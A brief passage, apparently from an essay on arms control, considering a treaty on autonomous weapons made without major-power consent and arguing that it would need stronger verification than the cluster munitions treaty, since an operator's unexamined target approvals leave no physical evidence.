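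The same route could produce a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russian or American consent, but several of the countries furthest ahead with such weapons would probably not join. The treaty would also need stronger checks than the one on cluster munitions, which relies largely on states' own reports. Unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions lie in fields where anyone can photograph them, but an operator who approves a target without looking at it leaves no such evidence.
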